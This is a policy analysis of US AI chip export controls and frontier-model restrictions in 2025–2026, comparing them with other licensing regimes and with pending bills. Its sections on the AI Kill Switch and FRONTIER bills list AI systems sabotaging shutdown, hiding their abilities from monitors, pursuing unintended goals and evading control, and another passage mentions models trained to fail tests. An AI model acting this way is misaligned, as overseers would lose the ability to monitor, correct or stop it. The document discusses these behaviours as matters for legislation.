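Companies that have a right to sue may still be unlikely to win. In 2024 the High Court dismissed a challenge by LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian businessmen, to a British order to sell a regional broadband provider. The court gave ministers wide latitude to judge the security risk, much as American courts do. A developer that challenged a Commission decision on systemic risk would start from a stronger position, because the judges could compare the decision with a written definition.

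## Are the decisions consistent?

Most of the American decisions stem from the same worry, that China will obtain chips or AI models that strengthen its armed forces and intelligence services. But officials have acted on that worry through thresholds, private letters, deals with other governments and informal requests, and have often changed course within months.

### Five criteria

People who disagree about whether to sell a chip to China can still agree on what would make such decisions consistent. Five criteria cover most of it:

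- Like treatment: officials treat two chips or two models the same way unless they differ in something that affects the danger.
- Reasons: officials publish why they decided as they did, in enough detail for an outsider to compare the reason with the facts.
- Foresight: a well-informed company could have seen the result coming before it committed its money.
- Changed facts: when officials reverse a decision, something that bears on their original reason has changed.
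- Relevance: officials ignore anything that the law gives them no ground to consider.

Outsiders can check very little else without published reasons. If BIS refuses one chip and approves another without explanation, they cannot tell which difference mattered. The statute determines which differences are relevant. ECRA allows controls for foreign-policy reasons, so an official may consider relations with Beijing, but it does not make revenue from licences or a company's loyalty a reason to approve or refuse an export.

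An agency can reverse a decision and still be consistent. Suppose BIS refuses to license a chip for China because Chinese companies make nothing as good, and six months later Huawei starts selling an equal chip. BIS could then approve the American chip without contradicting itself, because a refusal would no longer keep much from China's armed forces. But if Huawei had no such chip and BIS approved the sale because China had agreed to buy more soybeans, the danger BIS had cited would be as great as before. A new government may also weigh the same facts differently, and voters may have elected it to do so. The test is then whether it announced its new view and applied it to the next similar case.

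| Decision | Legal form | Published reason | Time to reversal | What had changed | Criteria in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 requirement, April 2025 | "Is informed" letter | Supercomputer risk, as Nvidia disclosed | About 3 months | A trade truce, then a 15% payment | Foresight, changed facts, relevance |
| H200 permission, December 2025 | Presidential post, then a tariff and a BIS rule | American technological leadership | Not reversed | Since the original ban: better American chips, a 25% charge | Like treatment, foresight, relevance |
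| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Published regulation | Diversion and misuse | 4 months; 22 until formal rescission | The administration | Changed facts |
| Gulf agreements, from May 2025 | Agreements, authorisations for named companies, a BIS rule | Military partnership, promises to prevent diversion | Not reversed | Promises on security and investment | Foresight, relevance |
| June 2026 directive | "Is informed" letter | Military-intelligence use, in a letter that the press published | 18 days | A new classifier, promises from Anthropic | Like treatment, reasons, foresight |
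| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Informal request | None | 13 days | More testing and meetings | Reasons, foresight |
| UK institute's access, reported September 2026 | Reported instruction to companies | None | Start date unknown; restored in October | Talks between the two governments | Reasons, foresight, changed facts |
| November 2026 rule | Published regulation | Diversion, remote access by Chinese companies | In force | Not applicable | Foresight, for the choice of countries |

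The government usually gave a public reason for its chip decisions, but it also took payments or promises of investment that had little to do with that reason. It mostly gave no public reason for its model decisions. In every row except the AI Diffusion Rule, it is doubtful that those affected could have foreseen the decision. That rule told buyers in advance how many chips they could have, but it never took full effect.

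### The H20 and the H200

The supercomputer risk that led officials to stop the H20 applied more strongly to the H200, but one can still read the two decisions as consistent. In the summer of 2025 the administration may have decided that keeping China dependent on American chips would protect the United States better than withholding them. The H20 licences in August and the H200 permission in December both follow from that view, so officials would have changed their minds only once.

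Their later statements do not fit this reading well. In its annual report for 2025, BIS still claimed credit for restricting the H20, and complained that the Biden administration had let companies export it "unlicensed and uncontrolled". In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so Bessent may have thought it fell within that limit. But the H200 has faster memory, and the government restricted the H20 because of its fast memory.

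The dependence argument would also support selling H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, where American officials could inspect them more easily than in Beijing. But BIS kept the presumption of denial for those sales. This is the clearest example of inconsistent treatment among the eight decisions because anyone can compare the two chips' datasheets.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but the two companies ended up in similar positions. On 26 June 2026, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 to just over 100 approved institutions, and OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers. Both companies did more work with officials, and each had a model on general sale within two weeks.

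The legal forms may differ because Fable 5 was already on sale when officials became alarmed, so it was too late to ask for a delay, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also agreed to the restriction, while Anthropic, according to the officials, had not.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 is harder to explain. In June an official defended the treatment of Anthropic by saying that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 did not cross even the company's own risk threshold. Either the government's tests showed that GPT-5.6 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, or officials were using a lower bar by the end of the month. On the day the preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. If that was right, officials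 may not have known whether they were treating the two companies alike.

The evidence therefore doesn't prove that officials favoured OpenAI, but Anthropic can't rule out favouritism because the government has published neither evaluation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

In May 2025 the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule burdened companies and insulted friendly countries. In November 2026 the administration imposed new licence requirements on five countries, most of them friendly, and set a low threshold for data centres with Chinese customers.

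Reports of Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia multiplied after the government dropped the old rule, and this new evidence could justify the change. But the government already knew about the danger when it dropped the rule. The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that BIS had been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal, since 2024. The administration's better defence is that the new rule is narrower. It has no national caps, and its data-centre threshold counts only computing power that companies from China and similar places can use. On that view, officials could object to restricting nearly everyone in 2025 and restrict a few risky routes in 2026 without contradicting themselves.

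### The case for open-ended tests

Supporters of discretion can point out that AI changes faster than officials can write regulations. A rule that listed the dangerous models of June 2026 would have missed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. A rule based on training computation would also miss a small model that learned its skills from a large one.

Companies also design products to stay within published limits, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Buyers get around published lists by changing their names. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) describes Tenco Technology, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS amended the entry in 2022 because the company had changed its name, and had to amend it again in 2024. An official who can block any shipment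 that poses an "unacceptable risk" does not have to update a list each time a buyer changes its name.

Precise wording can also leave unintended gaps. When BIS finally listed Megaspeed in November 2026, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, noticed that the entry lacked the usual footnote extending the trade ban to foreign-made products that contain American technology. BIS replied that its existing rules already covered every advanced AI chip, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

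Officials may also need discretion to protect secret sources. They may know from a spy or an intercepted message that a buyer is working for the Chinese military. If they had to prove this publicly, they might have to choose between losing the source and allowing the sale. This argument supports withholding the evidence, but not the reason for the decision. BIS published no intelligence when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies, but it did cite a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. Even that short statement gave the companies something to answer. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba said BIS had listed its Singaporean subsidiary by mistake and that the subsidiary had never diverted controlled chips.

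#### Kaplow's cost comparison

The most general argument for discretion comes from Louis Kaplow's 1992 analysis. Kaplow observed that a rule usually takes more effort to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to decide the answers in advance, while a standard takes more effort each time somebody has to interpret or apply it. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same kind of case comes up often. If cases are rare and differ from one another, it takes less effort to judge each one as it arises.

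As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $5.5 million to write and $20,000 to apply in each case, counting both the company's and the government's costs. Suppose an open-ended test costs $0.5 million to write but $120,000 to apply in each case, because lawyers and officials have to argue about what it means.

| | Rule | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing it | $5.5 million | $0.5 million |
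| Cost of each case | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Total for 10 model launches | $5.7 million | $1.7 million |
| Total for 1,000 chip orders | $25.5 million | $120.5 million |

The rule costs $5 million more to write and saves $100,000 a case, so it pays for itself after 50 cases. With these figures, the government should write a rule for chips and judge frontier models one at a time. That is roughly what it has done, although its chip rules increasingly rely on case-by-case review. The argument for judging models individually gets stronger if a rule goes out of date after a year, because the government then has to spend the $5.5 million again.

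However, counting launches leaves out the businesses that build products on a model, all of which have to guess whether the government will take it away. If 1,000 of them each spend $5,000 on a backup supplier for that reason, the open-ended test costs $5 million more. Its total for 10 launches rises to $6.7 million, and the rule is then cheaper.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, notes that his analysis needs modifying when officials decide about future conduct, as they do with licences. A careful decision is then worth more, because it directly controls what happens next, and companies' prior understanding of the law may matter less. An exporter that applies for a chip licence gets an answer before it ships anything, so a vague test is less likely to lead it into breaking the law. That protection did not help Anthropic, which had already launched Fable 5, or the data-centre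 operators who signed Chinese customers before November 2026.

### The case against them

Nvidia's loss on the H20 is the best measure so far of what an unpredictable decision costs a company. In April 2025 Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and it later recorded one of $4.5 billion. Nvidia would have lost its Chinese sales however the government had announced the H20 restriction. But the charge covered chips Nvidia had already made and supplies it had already ordered. Nvidia would have had much less of both if BIS had published a limit on memory bandwidth a year earlier. It could then have designed another chip just below the limit, which is why officials might prefer not to publish such limits.

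#### Bargaining

Companies and countries with no published test to meet will try to find out what officials want. The licences for Nvidia and Cerebras chips in the Gulf required the buyers' countries to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after promising the government much more than a fix for the jailbreak.

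A general rule can also include a bargain. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that would have applied something like the Gulf terms worldwide. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. A company that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give security assurances. The department withdrew the draft within weeks without explaining why. If the rule had taken effect, buyers would have known the conditions for a large order in advance, but those conditions would still have had little to do with the danger of diversion.

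#### Punishing critics

An official who does not have to explain a restriction can use it against a company for reasons other than security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that any president could call a model a danger to security and withdraw it "on a whim", for example because he considered it "too woke". It sees Emil Michael's threat of export controls as a reason for alarm.

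The best evidence that this has already happened comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, though two courts disagreed about whether officials had retaliated. Nobody has produced comparable evidence about the June 2026 directive. Anthropic went to court and won in California, so Cato overstates its case when it claims that a company has "no way to turn to the courts". Its argument is stronger for export controls, where a company would need proof of motive and officials can keep their reasons secret.

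Companies may also change their behaviour without any punishment. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that a developer must take part in the government's review to learn whether the classified benchmark covers its model. Taking part also gives it a say in which partners receive the model early, which is commercially valuable. A developer could therefore have good reasons to join even if it expected no penalty, so a high participation rate would not show how much pressure officials had applied.

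#### Allies and other suppliers

The United States loses some influence if foreign customers decide they cannot rely on American technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in May 2025 that American policy had sent "a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on us", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

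However, Smith was complaining about the AI Diffusion Rule, the most predictable measure in the table. The countries in its middle group knew how the rule treated them and disliked it. The November 2026 rule has a similar problem. Holland & Knight warn that chip designers based in Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Allies seem to object to strict or unequal treatment whether or not the United States publishes the rules in advance.

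Discretion raises another worry, that access may later be withdrawn. Britain's AI minister made this point in October 2026 while announcing that his country's testers had regained access to American models. So far the evidence is mostly statements by governments and company executives, and some of the companies, such as Microsoft, sell the products in question. The statements do not show that allies have bought fewer American chips or models as a result.

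### What the Entity List gap reveals

The pattern of decisions has at least four possible explanations: a vague test, divisions between departments, too few staff, or the habits of one administration. The Entity List helps distinguish between them because BIS has used the same statutory test for it since 2018 and publishes every addition.

Between 2018 and 2024, BIS added companies to the list every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher. It added 29 entries on 8 October 2025, according to International Trade Insights, and then none until it listed Megaspeed and the six other companies on 23 November 2026. That gap of 411 days was almost 12 times the earlier average. Philip Luck of CSIS, the Washington think tank, compares the list to whack-a-mole, since officials have to keep hitting new targets. He told Malay Mail (2026) that the pause was probably letting American technology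 reach adversaries.

The test's vagueness cannot explain the gap on its own. It lets officials stop acting without breaking the law, but something else must have made them stop, because the test was just as vague when BIS was adding companies every month. British ministers apply an equally undefined test and still publish short reasons for their orders.

Staffing does not explain much of it either. Commerce has lost a lot of employees, and that probably contributes to the delays in licensing. But BIS managed to add 142 entities in 2025. It also listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent complained on television, which suggests that it had been capable of doing so earlier. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before the government acted. (BIS may have had a respectable reason to wait, since the Justice Department was investigating the company and a listing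 could have alerted its suppliers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

The trade truce with China fits the timing much better. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which affected an estimated 20,000 companies in China. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October, the Commerce Department suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year and paused export-control actions affecting China. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the same day, China extended its suspension of some restrictions on American companies by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) attributes the Chinese decision to an agreement in the trade talks.

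Additions to the list had already slowed before the truce, so the truce does not fully explain the slowdown. Miller & Chevalier count only four sets of additions in 2025, all before the Busan meeting. At a rate of one every 35 days, there would be about ten a year.

Divisions between departments made the pause harder to end. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, reports that only Commerce could impose the restrictions the other departments wanted. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* cites people familiar with the discussions, who said Lutnick resisted because a listing might increase trade tensions with China. When other officials raised Megaspeed with Kessler, the head of BIS, he reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." These accounts come mostly from unnamed people on one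 side of a bitter dispute, and the Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick about the company in the White House.

But disagreements between departments do not explain the largest reversals in the table. Trump himself announced the H200 sales and agreed to the H20 payments, and he backed Lutnick when the other departments complained. His administration's habits explain more of the pattern than anything else. It prefers deals to published limits, treats security controls as something to trade with, and leaves important decisions to a few senior people. The Biden administration also changed its chip rules under the same statute, but it did so by publishing new thresholds after Nvidia had found a way around the old ones.

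A weakness of this explanation is that the current administration made seven of the eight decisions in the table. The Biden administration never faced a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws, and it might also have used private letters and informal requests if it had.

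## What would make the decisions more predictable?

A government can keep an open-ended test and still say who will apply it, how long a decision will take and how to challenge that decision. The United States has tried this for foreign takeovers, nuclear technology and encryption software, with mixed results.

### Foreign takeovers

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The President can block a purchase on "credible evidence" that the buyer might threaten national security, if no other law deals adequately with the danger. Congress listed ten factors for him to consider, including defence production, critical infrastructure and technological leadership, so a buyer knows what to address in its application. But he can also consider any other factor he finds appropriate.

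CFIUS's timetable is much firmer. It has 45 days for a review and 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide, so a case lasts at most 120 days unless the parties withdraw and refile. CFIUS generally can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless the parties misled it or broke their commitments. Anthropic had no such protection in June 2026, when officials let Fable 5 launch and restricted it three days later.

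The Treasury also publishes annual statistics. Parties filed 209 full notices in 2024, and the President blocked one deal. A lawyer can use these figures to tell a client that a typical purchase will probably go through, but the figures understate the risk because some buyers withdraw when they expect a refusal.

Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel shows that such a procedure cannot stop a president from taking a position before the review ends, or the next president from reversing the decision. Nippon Steel announced the $14.9 billion deal in December 2023. In March 2024, during his re-election campaign and long before CFIUS had finished its review, President Biden declared that U.S. Steel should stay American-owned. CFIUS failed to agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. Trump had also promised to block it, but he ordered a second review and approved the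 deal on 13 June. By then Nippon Steel had promised to invest $11 billion by 2028 and to give the government a "golden share", with a veto over steps such as moving the headquarters abroad.

The companies knew the deadlines throughout, but this did not help them predict either decision. CFIUS's procedure works best for routine deals that presidents don't know about. There are only a few frontier models, and presidents know about most of them, so cases like U.S. Steel would probably be more common under a similar procedure for AI.

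### Nuclear licences

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not license a reactor if it thinks the licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. That phrase is as vague as anything in ECRA, but regulators have written detailed criteria to go with it. For example, an applicant must show that after a serious accident, a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours, a dose its engineers can calculate before it applies.

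Regulators also settled some disputes about the phrase. In the 1960s Paul Siegel, who opposed the Turkey Point reactors in Florida, argued that Cuba might attack them. The NRC's predecessor made a rule that applicants need not design reactors to withstand an enemy state's attack. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1968, reasoning that Congress had mainly wanted to keep nuclear material from being lost or obtained by disloyal people.

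In 1978 Congress wrote criteria for reactor fuel exports into law. The buyer's country must accept international inspections, for instance, and promise not to use the fuel for explosives. An exporter can check most of these conditions, but the President can make exceptions. In May 1980 the NRC found that fuel for India's Tarapur power station did not qualify, because India had not opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. President Carter overrode the NRC the next month, arguing that a refusal would damage American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate allowed the shipment by 48 votes to 46. The criteria did not make the outcome predictable, but Carter had to defend his exception in public.

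Meeting detailed criteria can be slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, reported spending more than $500 million to prepare its first design for approval. The NRC took about six years to certify the design, and an AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

### Encryption exports

Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most strong encryption as a munition and licensed exports case by case. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to adding a way for the authorities to recover the keys. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and an attacker without a shortcut may have to try them all. Commerce dropped the key-recovery condition for these products in 1998.

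In January 2000 the US Commerce Department created a general exception that let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country after one technical review. Companies could usually ship after 30 days unless officials objected. People who published source code online only had to notify the government. Exporters could now plan according to what they sold and to whom, though many sales to foreign governments still needed individual licences.

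Officials made encryption export decisions more predictable by giving up most of their control, under pressure from industry, foreign competition and lawsuits such as Bernstein's and Junger's, not by finding a better definition of national security. The encryption reforms are therefore a good precedent for AI releases that officials expect to allow and only want to know about, but they offer less guidance on releases that officials may want to stop.

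### The kill switch bills

Several bills in Congress would create a procedure for restricting AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) mistakenly counts the Act among some 1,800 bills in state legislatures.

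Journalists also call Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act a "kill switch" bill. The bill would require developers to install a switch but let them decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy tried to fast-track it on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for drug prescriptions.

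Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The system must have done one of these things outside structured testing:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend;
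- hidden its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill covers systems that needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company could check both figures, but Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

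The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the restriction of Anthropic's models, when Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law", and to the break-in at Hugging Face. As written, the bill might not have applied to either. Amazon's research showed that people could misuse Fable 5, not that the model had escaped anyone's control. The bill also excludes structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. According to Lieu's office, the bill in its current form would not affect open-weight models.

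### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a fuller procedure. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary could restrict such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the model must also give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

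The figures narrow the test without turning it into a rule, because nobody can calculate whether a model will contribute to a billion dollars of damage. "Imminent" doesn't help much either, since the bill defines it as "present or impending". The procedure is more precise:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger can't wait.
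2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. He must disclose the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary needs a final order with written facts and reasons, which he must publish, with redactions if necessary.
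4. The final order lapses after 90 days unless he makes a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it as arbitrary or capricious.

The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and may attach a classified annex. The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

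| | June 2026 letter | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| What justifies a restriction | Risk of military-intelligence use; emerging technology | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reasons | A private letter | A report to Congress | Written; published for final orders |
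| Expiry | None | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Challenge | No ordinary judicial review | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Hearing, then district court |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would be "the exclusive means" for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even then, Lutnick might have been able to use ECRA in June by arguing that use by foreign military intelligence was a different reason. A proposal from the Center for American Progress would close this gap. The Center wants Congress to consider giving the President a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used".

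It would be hard for Congress to override a President's restriction. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision with a resolution that never goes to the President, so Congress would need either the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this by passing a law under which a restriction ends after, say, 60 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

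### Testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closer to requiring a licence for every frontier model. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in 2025. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers couldn't release a model without taking part, but the bill doesn't set a pass mark, so they wouldn't know what officials might do about a bad result.

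Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stay in force, but Broadband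 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had not been released.

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need Republican support to pass a law that Trump opposed. In September he dismissed calls for strong regulation, saying it would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules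 for frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

### Regulating companies and licensing private verifiers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose that regulation apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI rather than to individual models. Much of the danger depends on how a company guards its models and uses them internally, and a spending threshold may stay useful for longer than one based on a model's training.

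The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. A company could tell from its accounts which duties applied. But these duties would not determine whether a particular model was safe to release, and a developer could build a dangerous model while staying below the spending thresholds.

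The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions kept the catastrophic risks of its models below their benefits. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. It would not approve launches. Commerce would have to approve a verifier's benchmarks and methods in advance, so a developer could learn how the verifier would measure its models before hiring it.

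The main weakness is the verifier's lack of independence, because the developer would be its paying customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high grades to risky mortgage bonds while being paid by the issuers. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the industry and would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved proved unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem. However, the Act would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which would remove one of their reasons to be careful.

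### Fable 5 under a different procedure

Suppose the following procedure, which borrows from CFIUS and the two House bills, had been in force when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026:

- **Threshold.** A model needs government review if it can break into at least half of a set of well-defended test networks without human help. It can go on general sale only if its safeguards keep it below that level when expert testers try to get around them.
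- **Deadline.** Officials have 30 days before the launch to object. Afterwards they can act only on new evidence, and must give the developer 72 hours to respond unless the danger can't wait.
- **Reasons.** Any restriction comes with a public explanation and, if necessary, a classified annex.
- **Expiry.** A restriction lapses after 14 days unless officials make a new finding.
- **Appeal.** A judge with access to the annex decides within a week whether the restriction can stay in force while the case continues.

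With a published threshold, the two sides could have tested whether Amazon's technique raised Fable 5 above it. Running the same tests on GPT-5.5 would also have shown whether it should have been treated the same way.

Officials could publish the threshold and keep the test networks secret, but they would need many networks for the results to be reliable. Suppose the threshold is breaking into 50 per cent of the networks, and a model can break into 45 per cent on average, with each attempt independent. The model would reach the threshold by luck about 41 per cent of the time on a test with 20 networks, and about 9 per cent of the time on a test with 200. The larger test would take more time and give officials more secrets to protect.

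The review would have started on 10 May. Amazon's research was new evidence, so officials could still have acted on 12 June. If they had given Anthropic notice at 1 p.m. that Friday, it would have had until Monday 15 June, the day its technical staff actually met Commerce officials. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale for those three days, which could have been harmful if the danger was as serious as officials believed. To avoid that delay, they could have invoked the exception for urgent cases, but officials will be tempted to do that every time.

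A written explanation would have forced Lutnick to choose among the reasons officials gave at the time. If he had cited the jailbreak, Anthropic would have known what to fix. If he had cited suspected Chinese access to Mythos, he could have named the suspects in the annex. But even a vague public statement might have warned the suspects, and every judge, lawyer or member of Congress who reads an annex could leak it.

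The 14-day limit would have run out on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for selected users but kept Fable 5 offline. He would have needed a new finding to keep Fable 5 offline for the last four days. The limit would also have weakened his bargaining position, since Anthropic could have refused demands unrelated to the jailbreak and waited for the limit to expire. However, a dangerous model could return to the market if officials missed a renewal.

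A judge would have ruled by 19 June, 11 days before the restriction ended. Under the FRONTIER Act, an appeal would have taken longer than the restriction did. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on 13 June, Commerce would have had until 13 July to decide, and courts generally couldn't have intervened before a final order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have had to answer a petition filed on 13 June by 18 June, but a failure to answer would have counted as a refusal. A judge ruling quickly could misunderstand the technical evidence and put a hacking tool back on sale. The judge could limit that risk by restoring access first for Anthropic's own engineers and vetted customers.

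This procedure would do little about informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might cover a request based on an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill's remedy is to make the action unenforceable and let the developer sue, and a company that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue. Congress could instead require officials to put every such request in writing and send a copy to the relevant committees.

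### Thresholds go out of date

The 56-bit limit on encryption quickly became outdated. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Computing thresholds for AI may become outdated too. The largest Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026, so an American developer that built an equally capable model with as little computation would fall outside the FRONTIER Act. Officials would review the threshold at least every two years but could not lower it, only raise it.

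A test of what a model can do avoids part of this problem, because it would identify a dangerous model however cheaply its developer trained it. But the tests need updating too, and a restriction may stop being useful once similar models are free to download. Estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute suggest this could take only four to seven months. Congress could make thresholds lapse every year unless officials renew them. It could also let officials designate a model below the threshold if they give written reasons, much as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

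### Published criteria help evaders

A company that keeps its chip below a control threshold has done what the government wanted, provided the threshold measures the danger well. If the threshold measures only part of the danger, a design like Nvidia's H20, which fell just below the total processing performance (TPP) threshold but had fast memory, defeats the purpose of the control.

With models, the greater risk is that a developer trains its model to fail the test. Officials can reduce that risk by keeping the tasks secret, changing them often and testing models again after release. They would still need an emergency power for dangers that nobody thought to test for.

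### Licensing may favour large firms

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and tests over more sales. Under a demanding licensing system, that cost can be as high as the $500 million NuScale spent. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would let start-ups compete without unnecessary federal regulation (Office of Rep. Scott Franklin's *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership*).

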